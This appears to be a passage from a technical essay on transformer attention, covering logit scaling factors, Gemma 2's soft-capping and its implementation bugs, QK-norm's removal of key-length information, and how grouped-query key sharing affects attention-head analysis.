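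A scaling factor that grows with input length can make new computations possible. *Overcoming a Theoretical Limitation of Self-Attention* (2022) studies the task of deciding whether the first symbol in a string of zeros and ones is a 1. In one simple solution, a head gives the first symbol a logit of 1 and every other symbol a logit of 0, and the model chooses whichever value, 0 or 1, has more total attention weight. In a string of 1,000 symbols, the first has a weight of only 0.0027, so the others can easily outweigh it. If the model multiplies its logits by ln n, where n is the length of the string, the first symbol has a weight of n/(2n − 1). This is more than one half at any length, so the first symbol always determines the answer.

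The same work tested the factor on machine translation. It made no significant difference to translation quality when the training and test sentences had similar lengths, but it helped significantly when the model trained on sentences of up to 20 tokens and then translated longer ones. This fits the argument above, since ln n is constant when the length is fixed.

Researchers have proposed many versions of this idea, and developers have adopted some. In Meta's Llama 4, layers without position encoding multiply their queries by a factor that stays at 1 for roughly the first 8,000 positions and then grows with the logarithm of the position. In a long map from such a layer, rows near the bottom therefore have a lower temperature than rows near the top. *Learning to Focus* (2025) computes a temperature in every layer from the input itself, on the reasoning that lower layers may need softer attention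 and higher layers sharper attention. It limits the temperature to a fixed range because unrestricted temperatures drifted and made the model worse. The same head can therefore have different temperatures for two texts of the same length.

The proposals disagree about how fast the factor should grow, from the square root of log n to the square of log n. *A Unified Framework for Critical Scaling of Inverse Temperature in Self-Attention* (Hayase and Karakida, 2026) explains the disagreement by how close the other logits in a row are to the highest one. It counts the competing logits within each distance of the maximum and derives a critical factor from the counts. The softmax does not separate the top competitors if the factor is below this value, and the entropy of the row collapses if it is above. In the table, the competitors are all the same fixed distance from the maximum, so the factor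 has to grow with log n. If the logits were independent draws from a normal distribution, the top few would be close together and growth with the square root of log n would be enough. The right growth rate therefore depends on a head's logits and may well differ between heads in the same model.

| Source of the factor | Number that multiplies the dot product | Can the weights absorb it? |
|---|---|---|
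| Original design | 1/√d | yes |
| Gemma 2 27B | 1/√144, with d = 128 | yes |
| Gemma 3 27B | 1/√168, with d = 128 | yes, after QK-norm |
| muP | proportional to 1/d | yes |
| YaRN, s-fold extension | (0.1 ln s + 1)²/√d | yes, with further training |
| Llama 4, layers without position encoding | 1/√d, times a factor that grows with position | no |
| Scalable-Softmax | proportional to ln n | no |
| *Learning to Focus* | 1/τ, with τ computed from the input | no |

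A comparison between families therefore has to use more than one text length. Two models can have similar entropies on prompts of 500 tokens and very different ones at 50,000, because only one of them rescales its logits.

### Maps from software with the wrong factor

The weights can absorb a change in the scaling factor only if they are trained with it. If a finished model is run with a different factor from the one used in training, its attention maps will be wrong.

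Gemma 2 implementations have repeatedly used the wrong scaling factor. As mentioned in the first section, a wrong number in the 9B model's configuration file made every logit about 7 percent too large. Gerganov and Han (2024), in *llama : fix Gemma-2 Query scaling factors*, corrected the same error in llama.cpp, a popular program for running language models on ordinary computers. For a time, llama.cpp also made the 27B model's logits about 6 percent too large, because it divided by the square root of the head width, 128, instead of the square root of 144. The update *gemma : more consistent attention scaling for v2 and v3* fixed this. Other model families have had similar errors. For example, ggerganov (2025), in *models : fix the attn_factor for mistral3 graphs + improve consistency*, corrected the attention factor for Mistral 3 models in December 2025.

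A 7 percent error in the logits has little effect in a short row. In the example row, it raises the top weight from 0.67 to 0.68. The effect grows with the number of tokens, because a token needs a larger logit gap to get the same weight in a longer text, and the error is proportional to the gap. For example, a token whose logit is 7 above those of 1,100 equal competitors has a weight of 0.50, but this rises to 0.62 if the logits are 7 percent too large. The error also changes each layer's output, which alters the inputs to later layers.

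Researchers who record queries and keys and compute the maps themselves can easily use the wrong scaling factor. In Hugging Face's Gemma 2 code, the attention function defaults to 1/√d if the caller does not pass a factor, which is right for the 9B model but wrong for the 27B. To get correct maps, a tool has to rotate the queries and keys, multiply their dot products by the factor, apply the cap, mask the later positions, and take the softmax, in that order. It is worth checking at least one map computed this way against the weights the model returns.

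### What a cap of 50 does

Soft-capping replaces each logit x with

c × tanh(x/c)

where c is the cap and tanh is an S-shaped curve that runs from −1 to 1. *Gemma 2* sets c to 50 in every attention layer. The third row of the table gives the slope of the curve, which is the fraction of a small difference between two logits that survives the cap.

| Logit before the cap | 5 | 10 | 20 | 40 | 60 | 100 |
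|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Logit after the cap | 4.98 | 9.9 | 19.0 | 33.2 | 41.7 | 48.2 |
| Slope | 0.99 | 0.96 | 0.86 | 0.56 | 0.31 | 0.07 |

Soft-capping hardly changes small logits. In the example row, the weights stay the same to two decimal places. It compresses large logits much more, shrinking the gap between logits of 60 and 100 from 40 to 6.5. Rybakov and colleagues suggest thinking of the cap as a temperature that adapts to the size of the logits. It acts like a temperature of about 3 near 60 and about 14 near 100.

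Even so, the change can be hard to see on a map. A gap of 6.5 still gives the first token about 680 times the weight of the second, so in a short row the first token keeps more than 99.8 percent of the weight. The cap's effect becomes visible when the row has many other tokens. If 680 tokens have logits of 60, together they receive about as much weight as the token at 100. Without the cap, they would receive almost none.

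In Gemma 2, the cap also makes the map depend on the overall level of a row's logits, as well as the differences between them. Without a cap, only the differences matter, so logits of 12, 11 and 10 give the same weights as logits of 2, 1 and 0. With a cap of 50, the first set gives 0.65, 0.25 and 0.10, which is slightly flatter than without it. Logits of 102, 101 and 100 give 0.36, 0.33 and 0.31, so the head's preference almost disappears. Nobody can undo the cap from a finished map, because the weights determine the logits only up to an added constant, and the effect of the cap depends on that constant.

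How much the cap matters in practice depends on how often real heads produce logits of 40 or more, and there appears to be no published count for Gemma 2. The Gemma Team tested the effects of shared keys, depth and window size, but reported no test of the cap. *Photonic Exponential Approximation via Cascaded TFLN Microring Resonators toward Softmax* (2026), a study of optical hardware, reports a related measurement for two small GPT-2 models. It records the gap between the highest and lowest logit in each row, first over all tokens and then over only those that hold 99.9 percent of the weight. The second figure is useful because tokens with negligible weight can dominate the first. For Gemma 2, a researcher would have to record the logits themselves before they reach the tanh, because the same gap can occur at a level where the cap has almost no effect or at one where it flattens the differences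 between logits.

*House of Cards* (2024) found that Gemma 2's 2B and 9B models attend strongly to recent tokens, especially the current one, while the other families in the study give a large share of their attention to a single early token. Gemma 2 27B has no such token either. The cap might explain this difference, since it limits how far one token's logit can rise above the rest. But Gemma 2 also has sliding windows in half its layers and an extra normalization after each attention step, and *House of Cards* does not separate their effects from the cap's.

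### Software that leaves the cap out

Programs that run language models usually offer several implementations of attention. The plain one, which Hugging Face calls "eager", computes the full map before using it. Faster ones, such as flash attention, work through the map in small blocks and never store all of it. Since the fast code computes the softmax internally, it must also apply the cap there, and much of this code couldn't do so when Google released Gemma 2.

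Hugging Face's code applies the cap itself only in the eager version. It passes the value 50 to the other implementations, which each have to apply it. In *Default attention to eager implementation*, staff member lysandre wrote that most of the issues with Gemma 2 came from having the fast versions on by default, and switched the 27B model to the eager one. This hints that some logits reach the cap, though other faults in the fast versions could also explain the issues. Hugging Face's *Gemma2* documentation nevertheless includes an example that loads the 27B model with PyTorch's fast attention function. In llama.cpp, the update that added both of Gemma 2's caps, *llama*, switched flash attention off for these models with a warning that the two were incompatible. In *CPU/CUDA*, JohannesGaessler later built the cap into the flash attention code.

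A researcher may measure a model's behaviour with a fast implementation and then switch to the eager one to get the attention maps. If the fast implementation leaves out the cap, the maps and the behaviour come from two slightly different models. It takes little time to record the library version and the implementation used, and to check that both implementations give the same output on a few prompts.

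Google dropped the attention cap in Gemma 3 and normalized the queries and keys instead (QK-norm). Ji (2025), in *Gemma explained*, a series on Google's developer blog, says that this made the model more accurate and faster, but gives no figures. The speedup is plausible because QK-norm happens before the dot product and so works with any fast attention implementation.

An experiment by Rybakov and colleagues, from when Gemma 2 was new, also found better accuracy with QK-norm than with a cap. Training was equally robust with QK-norm or a cap of 50; both versions worked at a learning rate of 0.04 and failed at 0.06. But at a normal learning rate, QK-norm reduced perplexity, a measure of how badly a model predicts text, from 11.19 to 10.84. With the cap, perplexity was 11.24, within the 0.1 margin of error of the standard version. Combining the two allowed a learning rate of 0.06, with a perplexity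 of 11.00. The experiment used one small model, and its stability tests used a single random seed, so it is better read as background to Google's decision than as a guide to current models.

### Removing the other cap

Gemma 2 has a second cap that is easy to confuse with the first. After the last layer, the model computes a score, also called a logit, for every entry in its vocabulary and passes these scores through the same formula with c set to 30. This output cap is applied after all attention is computed, so it does not affect the attention maps for a given text. It can still make Gemma 2 look different from other families in a study of mechanisms, and one study has measured by how much.

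In *Whose Effect Is It?*, Tanyel and Ayvaz (2026) derived a linear approximation that predicts how much a model's output changes when part of its internal state is copied from one input to another. They tested it on the last internal state before the output in fourteen models. It worked well in thirteen of them, with a median error between 0.05 and 3.8 percent for the total effect of switching the input. The exception was Gemma 2 9B, where some direction in the state had a larger effect than the predicted maximum in 47 of 71 tasks.

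Someone might have concluded that Gemma 2 arranges information in its final state in an unusual way. Tanyel and Ayvaz instead removed the output cap and left the weights, the inputs and the internal states as they were. The number of tasks above the maximum fell from 47 to 0. They also compared five measures of how well the approximation fits with the values for three other families of similar size:

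| Median over tasks | With cap | Without cap | Other families | Gap closed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Error in the estimated total effect | 0.061 | 0.033 | 0.025–0.039 | 100% |
| Proportion of tasks in which a trained direction exceeds the maximum | 0.21 | 0.00 | 0.00 | 100% |
| Error in the maximum predicted from an angle | 0.073 | 0.056 | 0.046–0.050 | 74.5% |
| Agreement between gradients on one direction | 0.98049 | 0.99988 | 0.99995–0.99996 | 99.6% |
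| Error in the effect of that direction | 0.061 | 0.032 | 0.027–0.038 | 100% |

Most of the apparent difference between the families thus came from the soft cap, a single operation at the end of the model. The raw scores of the two candidate answers had a median size of about 42, or 1.4 times the cap, where the slope of the capping curve is only 0.22 and changes quickly. A linear approximation does poorly there, particularly since the model's final normalization makes the scores even larger midway between the two inputs. Some of the difference remained without the cap, and the researchers decided to treat Gemma 2 separately only after they had seen its results. Still, removing the cap tests its effect directly, so most of the gap is unlikely to have a deeper explanation.

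The attention cap is harder to test cleanly. If a researcher switches it off throughout Gemma 2, each layer passes altered vectors to the next, so the maps in the upper layers reflect both the cap's direct effect and the changes from earlier layers. She could instead run the model normally, save the logits from before the cap, and compute each map from them with and without the cap. The difference between the two maps would be the cap's direct effect on that head. It would not show what maps Gemma 2 would have learned without a cap, because the model was trained with one.

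## What does normalizing queries and keys take away?

QK-norm, which replaced the cap in Gemma 3, keeps logits from growing too large by giving queries and keys a standard length. But their original lengths can carry information about individual tokens. Qwen3 uses QK-norm and Llama 3 doesn't, so their attention maps could differ because only Llama 3 can use that information.

### Length and angle

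The dot product of two vectors equals the product of their lengths and the cosine of the angle between them. We can therefore write the attention logit as

s(i, j) = c × |q(i)| × |k(j)| × cos θ(i, j)

where c is the scaling factor. The cosine measures how well the directions of the query and key match. It is 1 if they point the same way, 0 if they are at right angles and −1 if they are opposite.

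The query length |q(i)| multiplies every logit in row i, so doubling it halves the attention temperature for that position alone. A head can therefore attend sharply from one position and broadly from the next, even if the two queries point in the same direction.

The key length |k(j)| appears in every logit of column j. If the second token's key doubles in length in the example row with logits of 2, 1 and 0, its logit rises from 1 to 2, and the weights change from 0.67, 0.24 and 0.09 to 0.47, 0.47 and 0.06. For a query that points away from the key, a longer key makes the logit more negative, but this changes the exponential less. Going from 1 to 2 adds 4.67 to the exponential, while going from −1 to −2 subtracts only 0.23. Over queries in all directions, a longer key therefore attracts more weight on average. *QUEST* (2026), which proposes normalizing only the keys, likewise describes query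 length as controlling sharpness and key length as controlling how much attention a token generally attracts.

Without QK-norm, key lengths vary a lot. *Sparse Attention as a Range Searching Problem* (2026) recorded them in Qwen2.5-7B while the model generated 128 tokens. They varied widely within each layer, and the median grew substantially with depth. The measurement covers a single short text, and variation alone doesn't show whether the model uses these differences.

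### Why developers normalize

Henry, Dachapally and colleagues (2020), in *Query-Key Normalization for Transformers*, introduced the method for translation between languages with little training data. They worried that because dot products have no upper limit, a token whose logit is only slightly larger in relative terms can take almost all the attention weight. For example, logits of 760, 752 and 750 give the first token 99.96 percent of the weight. They therefore scaled every query and key to length 1, which turns the dot product into a cosine, and multiplied it by a learned number g.

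Without that number, the score for English to Vietnamese fell from 33.24 to 24.53 on BLEU, a standard measure of translation quality. Cosines lie between −1 and 1, so in a 72-token sentence, a key that matched the query perfectly would get only 9 percent of the weight, even if the other 71 keys pointed in exactly the opposite direction.

QK-norm became popular for a different reason, to stop training from failing. Dehghani, Djolonga and colleagues (2023), in *Scaling Vision Transformers to 22 Billion Parameters*, found that training failed after a few thousand steps for image models with around 8 billion parameters. The logits grew so large that nearly all the weight in a row went to one token, and normalizing the queries and keys prevented this. *Small-scale proxies for large-scale Transformer training instabilities* (2023) reproduced the problem in much smaller models by raising the learning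 rate. The paper suggests that logits grow easily because they depend on the product of the query and key weights, so growth in both compounds.

In a blog post on QK-norm, Mukherjee recounts how the team training Marin 32B, an open language model, tried several remedies for sudden jumps in the loss. These failed, but adding QK-norm partway through training worked. He also quotes Alibaba's report on Qwen3, which says that the model adds QK-norm to stabilize training and removes the biases used in Qwen2, which are learned constant vectors added to the queries, keys and values. Both changes affect the queries and keys, so comparing Qwen3 with an older Qwen model doesn't isolate the effect of QK-norm.

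### One length per head or one per layer

Current models mostly use a version based on the root mean square (RMS) of a vector's entries. For a query of width d, it is

q̂(i) = g ⊙ q(i) / RMS(q(i)), with RMS(q) = |q| / √d

where ⊙ means entry-by-entry multiplication and g is now a list of learned gains, one per entry. Keys get the same treatment with their own gains. Dividing by the RMS gives every vector a length of √d, whatever its length was before. RoPE then rotates the vectors, which doesn't change their length.

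The gains are the same for every token and typically start at 1, as in the experiments of *Most Transformer Modifications Still Do Not Transfer at 1-3B* (2026). They can raise or lower the overall temperature, but they can't restore the original length of a token's query or key. If training makes the gains uneven, a vector that points mostly along high-gain entries comes out longer than one that doesn't, so lengths can still differ somewhat after QK-norm, but only because of direction. This can't happen in Llama 4, since the code that Mukherjee quotes normalizes without gains.

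Model families also differ in what they normalize. Qwen3 and Gemma 3 use a per-head form, which computes a separate RMS for each head. OLMo 2 and OLMo 3 use a per-layer form, which joins the queries of all heads into one vector and divides it by a single RMS, then does the same for the keys. *SwiftQK* (Kim, Han and Kim, 2026) describes a practical drawback of the per-layer form. When several GPUs share a layer, they have to exchange information before any of them can normalize its part.

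The forms differ in their gains too. The formula in Bertsch and colleagues gives each head its own gains in the per-head form, but the Qwen3 code creates only one set of d gains per layer for queries and one for keys. *QK-Normed MLA* (2026) describes this sharing as common practice. Shared gains can't give two heads in the same layer different temperatures, so any such difference has to come from the directions of their queries and keys.

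In the per-layer form, a head's vectors can still vary in length. Choi, Kim and Kim (2026) show in *Text Capability Loss in Vision-Language Adaptation* that this length depends on the head's share of the layer's total. In a layer with 32 heads of width 128 and gains of 1, the joined query has a length of 64, and a head with an even share gets a query of length 11.3. If a head's queries and keys are both half that long, its logits are a quarter as large. The shares can also change from token to token, so the same token can have a long key in one head and a short one in another. However, the per-layer form learns a separate gain for every entry of every head, so training can scale up a head that is weak across all tokens.

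The table in the first section lists "yes" under QK-norm for both OLMo 3 and Qwen3, but only Qwen3 removes the length of a token's query and key vectors in each head.

### A ceiling on the logit

With per-head QK-norm and gains of 1, both vectors have length √d. The usual scaling factor is 1/√d, so the logit becomes

s(i, j) = (1/√d) × √d × √d × cos θ = √d × cos θ

For a head width of 128, the default for Qwen3 in Hugging Face's *Transformers documentation*, the largest possible logit is √128, or about 11.3. Suppose one key reaches it while all the others are at right angles to the query and so have logits of 0. The exponential of 11.3 is about 82,000, so among 8,192 tokens the matching key gets 82,000 / (82,000 + 8,191), or 0.91 of the weight. Among 131,072 tokens it gets only 0.38, even though its logit is as large as possible.

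The limit loosens if the query and key gains are slightly larger or if the other keys point slightly away from the query. The table shows the highest possible weight in the original case, with all query and key gains at 1.2, and with the gains still at 1 but the other keys' logits at −2.

| Tokens | Gains of 1, others at 0 | Gains of 1.2, others at 0 | Gains of 1, others at −2 |
|---|---|---|---|
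| 1,000 | 0.99 | over 0.99 | over 0.99 |
| 8,192 | 0.91 | over 0.99 | 0.99 |
| 131,072 | 0.38 | 0.99 | 0.82 |
| 1,048,576 | 0.07 | 0.92 | 0.37 |

Gains have a large effect because the query gain and the key gain multiply each other inside an exponential. With gains of 1.2, the ceiling rises by a factor of 1.44, to 16.3. In general, the ceiling is at most √d times the largest query gain times the largest key gain. Anyone can check whether the ceiling matters in a released model by reading the gains from its weights. The ceiling also depends on the scaling factor. Gemma 4 sets this factor to 1, so with gains of 1 the ceiling would be d instead of √d, which is too high to be a practical limit.

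The 11.3 limit also doesn't apply to OLMo. In the 32-head example, a head's logits could reach 362 if it held the whole length of both the query and the key, but only 2.8 if it held half its even share of each.

### Shuffling the key lengths

Tao, Qiao and colleagues (2026), in *Large Language Models Without QK-Normalization*, tested whether models use the lengths. At each of five sizes, they trained one language model with standard attention, one with QK-norm and one with QK-MAP, their own method. The smallest models trained on 2 billion tokens and the largest on 20 billion. QK-MAP passes each token's vector through sines and cosines with learned frequencies, then computes the query and key from the result. The vector of sines and cosines has a fixed length, but its pattern changes when the input vector gets longer, so it keeps information about magnitude. Models of the same size shared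 their data, data order and random seed.

| Parameters | Standard | QK-norm | QK-MAP |
|---|---|---|---|
| 190 million | 4.19 | 4.10 | 3.98 |
| 370 million | 3.54 | 3.52 | 3.45 |
| 760 million | 3.16 | 3.16 | 3.13 |
| 1 billion | 3.09 | 3.09 | 3.07 |
| 7 billion | 2.89 | 2.90 | 2.86 |

The numbers are losses on held-out text, in nats per token, and lower is better. QK-MAP had the lowest loss at every model size. Standard attention and QK-norm were nearly tied from 760 million parameters up, but similar losses alone don't show that the two designs work similarly inside.

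The shuffling test suggests otherwise. Tao and colleagues ran the 190-million-parameter models on 128 passages of 512 tokens. In every layer, just before the dot product, they replaced each key's length with that of the key at the same position in another passage, keeping its direction unchanged. This should worsen the predictions of a model that uses key lengths to mark particular tokens. The loss rose by 0.188 with standard attention, which is an increase of about 21 percent in perplexity, and by 0.00012 with QK-norm, which is statistically indistinguishable from zero. Because lengths moved only between keys at the same position, the test doesn't measure the effect of any information that key length carries about position alone, such as a distinctive length for first tokens.

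An attention map could not have revealed this, because the softmax receives only the finished logit. A token can get a weight of 0.6 because its key is long or because its key's direction matches the query well, and the map will be the same. Two models could produce identical maps for a text, one relying on length and the other on angle, and shuffling the lengths would hurt only the first model's performance. Because the test intervenes on the computation, it supports the claim that standard attention's mechanism uses a source of information that the QK-norm model's doesn't.

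The contrast between 0.188 and 0.00012 is less impressive than it looks. These models use per-layer QK-norm, which makes the length of the whole layer's key, with all 12 heads joined together, nearly constant. The main test shuffles that same length, and shuffling nearly equal numbers changes almost nothing, so a result near zero was close to guaranteed. The 0.188 is more informative because it shows that standard attention depends on these lengths.

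In an appendix, Tao and colleagues also shuffle the lengths separately for each head, with a very different result.

| Rise in loss after shuffling | Standard | QK-norm | QK-MAP |
|---|---|---|---|
| Key lengths, whole layer | 0.188 | 0.00012 | 0.194 |
| Key lengths, each head | 0.769 | 0.628 | 0.330 |
| Query lengths, whole layer | 0.017 | 0.00001 | 0.006 |
| Query lengths, each head | 0.176 | 0.102 | 0.018 |

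Separate shuffling hurt the QK-norm model nearly as much as the standard one. The model had evidently learned to vary how a token's key length is divided among heads, which per-layer normalization allows. OLMo 2 and OLMo 3 might well do the same. Qwen3 and Gemma 3 normalize each head separately, which prevents this except for the variation that uneven gains allow. I expect separate shuffling to do much less harm there, but Tao and colleagues did not test that form.

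The test used the study's smallest models after only 2 billion tokens of training, and larger or longer-trained models may depend more or less on key lengths. Each design also had only one training run. The researchers have an interest in the outcome, since the case for QK-MAP rests on lengths being useful. The test also can't show that the QK-norm model lacks the information, because the model may have learned to express a token's importance through the direction of its key, by pointing it toward where most queries point. Its loss was lower than the standard model's at this size, so it at least compensated for what normalization removed.

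In a cruder experiment on a larger model, Choi and colleagues inserted per-head QK-norm, with gains of 1, into the finished Qwen2.5-3B and then trained it to handle images. At the first checkpoint they evaluated, it scored 11 on an instruction-following test, compared with 59.9 for the original model, and it stayed behind an otherwise identical version without QK-norm throughout. The insertion also changed the temperature of every head, so we can't attribute the damage to the lost token lengths alone. But the result shows that the rest of a trained model adapts to the kind of queries and keys it has.

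### Attention to inserted evidence

Tao and colleagues also looked for differences in the attention maps of their 7-billion-parameter models. They hid a relevant piece of text (the evidence) among distracting text and added a question at the end. Then they measured the contrast between the attention from the question's last token to the evidence and its attention to the distractors, averaged over all layers.

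| Prompts | Standard | QK-norm | QK-MAP |
|---|---|---|---|
| One piece of evidence | 0.272 | 0.238 | 0.338 |
| Two pieces | 0.352 | 0.318 | 0.426 |
| Three pieces | 0.418 | 0.415 | 0.506 |
| Mixed tasks | 0.342 | 0.290 | 0.386 |

QK-norm gave the lowest contrast on all four sets, but its gap to standard attention ranged from 15 percent on mixed tasks to less than 1 percent with three pieces of evidence. The logit ceiling is an unlikely cause, because the single-evidence prompts had at most 600 tokens, and at that length even a ceiling of 11.3 would let one token receive 99 percent of the weight. Contrast measures only where the models attend, not whether they answer correctly.

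Attention to the first token also differed, but the direction of the difference depended on text length. In 32-token texts, the first token received 22.5 percent of the attention with standard attention and 21.1 percent with QK-norm. In 512-token texts, it received 3.9 percent with standard attention and 4.2 percent with QK-norm. A researcher who tested only one length could therefore have reported either design as attending more to the first token, depending on the length chosen.

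All of these texts are short by current standards. On long texts, researchers at Cohere found that QK-norm makes models perform worse. Bertsch and colleagues later found the same, but the two groups disagree about how QK-norm affects attention entropy.

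## What does sharing keys among heads change?

Most model families have reduced the number of sets of keys in each layer by having heads share them. In the first section's table, every head in Pythia has its own keys, while in gpt-oss-20b each group of eight heads shares one set. Sharing saves memory. It also saves time, because loading the stored keys and values for each new token can take longer than the arithmetic.

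### One layer, three layouts

A key-value head is one set of keys and its matching set of values. *GQA* (Ainslie, Lee-Thorp et al., 2023) sorts attention designs by how many key-value heads a layer has. Multi-head attention (MHA) has one for every query head, multi-query attention (MQA) has one for the whole layer, and grouped-query attention (GQA) has a number in between. Llama 3.1 8B has 32 query heads per layer, each 128 wide, and 8 key-value heads. The table compares its layout with MHA and MQA.

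| Layout | Key-value heads | Query heads per key-value head | Numbers stored per token and layer |
|---|---|---|---|
| MHA | 32 | 1 | 8,192 |
| GQA, as in Llama 3.1 8B | 8 | 4 | 2,048 |
| MQA | 1 | 32 | 256 |

Ainslie and colleagues converted a trained MHA model, T5-XXL, by averaging the key and value matrices within each group of heads and then training for 5 percent of the original number of steps. With 8 key-value heads, the average score on seven tasks went from 47.2 to 47.1, and the time per example fell from 1.51 to 0.28 seconds. With a single key-value head, the score was 46.6 and the time was 0.24 seconds. They did not train a GQA model of this size from scratch.

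In the Llama layout, heads 1 to 4 use the first set of keys, heads 5 to 8 the second, and so on. The logit of head h in group g is

s_h(i, j) = c × [q_h(i) · k_g(j)]

The query still has the index h, so every head has its own queries. Each head also has its own output matrix O, so two heads that read the same values can write different things.

### Different maps from the same keys

Heads in a group can have completely different attention maps even though they share keys. For example, suppose the head width is 2, the scaling factor is 1, and three tokens have the keys (2, 0), (0, 2) and (0, 0). A head with the query (1, 0.5) has logits of 2, 1 and 0, which give weights of 0.67, 0.24 and 0.09. A second head in the group with the query (−1, −0.5) has logits of −2, −1 and 0, which give the same weights in reverse order, 0.09, 0.24 and 0.67.

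If a fourth token has the key (2, 2), its logit is the sum of the first two tokens' logits for any query. A head that gives those two tokens logits of 2 and 1 must give the fourth a logit of 3, and so most of its attention weight. With MHA, another head could avoid this restriction by learning different keys, but with GQA the restriction applies to every head in the group.

The general version uses the rank of a matrix, the number of its rows that are not combinations of the others. Write Q_h for the matrix whose rows are head h's queries over a text of n tokens, and K for the matrix of shared keys. Before the causal mask, the head's logits are

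S_h = c Q_h Kᵀ

In any design, the rank of a single head's S_h is at most the head width d, because every row is a linear combination of the d rows of Kᵀ. If we stack the logits of all four heads in a group, the rows are still combinations of the same d rows, so the rank is at most 128, whereas four MHA heads of the same width could reach 512. For the whole layer, the limit is 1,024 with 8 key-value heads and 4,096 with 32. RoPE doesn't raise the limit, because the model rotates the shared keys before the query heads use them, as the formulas in *Multi-Head Low-Rank Attention* (2026) show.

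The limit on rank applies only to the logits, and the softmax can give the attention weights a much higher rank. Suppose the keys of 100 tokens lie at different points on a circle, and each token has a very long query that points at its own key. The logits have rank 2, but each token gives nearly all its weight to itself, so the attention map is close to the identity matrix, which has rank 100.

A reader therefore can't see key sharing by looking at maps, but it does leave a trace in the logarithms of the weights. The logarithm of a weight is the logit minus a constant for the row, which adds at most 1 to the rank. For the four heads of a group, the stacked logarithms have rank at most 129, compared with 513 for four MHA heads. (To avoid the mask, use rows from the second half of the text and columns from the first. A logit cap would break the argument, and rounding of very small weights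 would blur it.)

*Cost-Optimal Grouped-Query Attention for Long-Context Modeling* (2025) varied the numbers of query heads and key-value heads separately in models with 1.2 billion parameters. Adding query heads lowered the loss more than adding the same number of key-value heads, although both changes added the same number of parameters. This suggests that extra ways of querying the same keys help more than extra keys, at least for average loss.

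DeepSeek's models share keys differently, through multi-head latent attention (MLA). According to the *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report* (2024), each layer compresses a token's vector into one short latent vector, from which every head computes its own keys and values. A separate short key, common to all heads, carries the RoPE rotation. In DeepSeek-V2, the latent vector is four head widths long and the rotated key is half a head width (*A Review of DeepSeek Models' Key Innovative Techniques*, 2025), so the stacked logits of all heads in a layer have rank at most 4.5 times the head width. Little is known about how this changes what heads learn. In *Through the Bottleneck*, S, Sojitra and Chauhan (2026) found that a small MLA model's five induction heads, which continue repeated sequences, were all in the same layer. They did not train an MHA model for comparison, and they call the result an initial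 data point.

### 1,024 heads are not 1,024 samples

Query heads that share keys and values are related, so a study that compares Llama 3.1 8B with another model shouldn't treat the model's 1,024 query heads as separate observations when calculating the uncertainty of an average over them. *Transformer Connectomics* (Li, Han and colleagues, 2026) measured how strongly each head in this model writes at each token of a 50,000-token sample, and removed the part that follows the overall size of the model's vectors. The average strength of correlation was 0.360 between heads in the same group, meaning heads that share keys and values, and 0.176 between heads in different groups of the same layer. When an algorithm sorted heads into communities using these correlations alone, an average of 79.5 percent of a group's heads landed in the same community, compared with 68.5 percent by chance.

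Li and colleagues measured output, not maps, so some of this correlation may come from the shared values. If a token has a long value vector, all four heads write more when they attend to it. Still, it gives a feel for the problem. When N heads come in groups of m and have a correlation of ρ within groups, their average is about as precise as that of

N / [1 + (m − 1) ρ]

independent heads. If entropy had a correlation of 0.36 within groups, 1,024 heads would be worth about 490. A simple remedy is to resample whole groups when calculating the uncertainty, or whole layers, since heads in different groups are correlated too.

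Heads also resemble each other for reasons other than shared keys. In *ProxyAttn*, Wang, He and colleagues (2025) took the 1,024 tokens that one head of Llama 3.1 8B weights most in a text of about 8,000 tokens and measured how much attention mass other heads in the layer put on them. The mass was high in every layer they show except the first, and considerable overlap remained when they left out the text's first tokens, which many heads attend to anyway. The heads differed mainly in how widely they spread their weight.

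They then used this similarity to speed up long prompts. They averaged the queries and keys of several heads into one "proxy" head, used its attention map to rank blocks of text by importance, and let each real head skip the less important blocks. A single proxy was enough for all 32 heads in Llama 3.1 8B. On RULER, a set of long-text tasks, the model scored 90.2 with about 69 percent of the attention computation skipped, compared with 89.5 with full attention. A long-context version of Qwen2.5-7B needed about four proxies, one for each of its key-value heads, and scored 87.3, compared with 87.9 with full attention.

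Wang and colleagues suspect that Qwen needs more proxies because seven of its query heads share each set of keys, compared with four in Llama, but something else about the two families probably matters more. In their own results, a single proxy worked fairly well for Llama 3.1 70B, which has eight query heads per set, scoring 62.2 compared with 65.0 for full attention. The test is also lenient, because heads can agree on which eighth of a text is important and still have maps with a low cosine similarity.

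### Which head corresponds to which?

Someone who compares Llama 3.1 8B with an MHA model of the same shape can pair each of Llama's 32 query heads with one of the MHA model's 32 by their attention maps. The key matrices that help produce those maps can't be paired one to one, because four query heads in Llama share a key matrix, while each of their partners in the MHA model has its own. The shared matrix therefore has no single counterpart, and the average of the four MHA matrices may not resemble any of them.

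Work on converting MHA models to GQA has the same difficulty. Rotating a head's queries and keys together leaves every dot product unchanged, so two heads can have different weights but compute the same logits. *Align Attention Heads Before Merging Them* (2024) therefore aligns heads before comparing them, then looks for the grouping with the highest total similarity. There are about 6 × 10¹⁹ ways to divide 32 heads into 8 groups of four, so it searches by swapping random pairs of heads. It runs the search once with similarity between keys and once with similarity between values, and the two runs may produce different groups. A claim that a GQA head "corresponds" to certain MHA heads therefore depends on which measure the researcher picked.

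### What one removal disables

To find out which heads a behaviour depends on, researchers remove heads and see what breaks. In an MHA model, "removing a head" is fairly clear. In a GQA model it can mean several things. For one layer of Llama 3.1 8B:

| Set to zero | Maps that become uniform | Heads that stop writing |
|---|---|---|
| One head's queries | 1 | 0 |
| One head's output | 0 | 1 |
| One set of shared keys | 4 | 0 |
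| One set of shared values | 0 | 4 |

*QK-Wanda* (2026), which deletes individual weights to make models smaller, has to allow for the same asymmetry, because deleting a key weight changes every head in the group, while deleting a query weight changes only one query head.

Whether a study counts query heads or key-value heads can by itself create a difference between model families. *DuoAttention* (Xiao, Tang and colleagues, 2024) measured what share of key-value heads need the whole text rather than only the first and most recent tokens. To find a hidden sentence in a long text about as well as with full attention in every head, an MHA version of Llama 2 7B needed full attention in 25 percent of its key-value heads, and a GQA version of Llama 3 8B needed it in 50 percent. These percentages don't show that Llama 3 relies on twice as many such heads, because several query heads share each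 key-value head in a GQA model.

But suppose that 25 percent of query heads need the whole text in both models. A group of four has to keep the whole text if any of its heads needs it. If such heads are scattered at random, 68 percent of groups (1 − 0.75⁴) contain at least one. If they always occur together in the same groups, 25 percent of groups do. The observed 50 percent lies between these figures, so the two models could have the same share of query heads that need the whole text.

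Studies can prevent this confusion by stating what they count as a head. For example, *Competing Learning in Hybrid Architectures* (2026) defines a "masked head" as one key-value head whose four query heads can see only part of the text.

### Pythia against Qwen2.5

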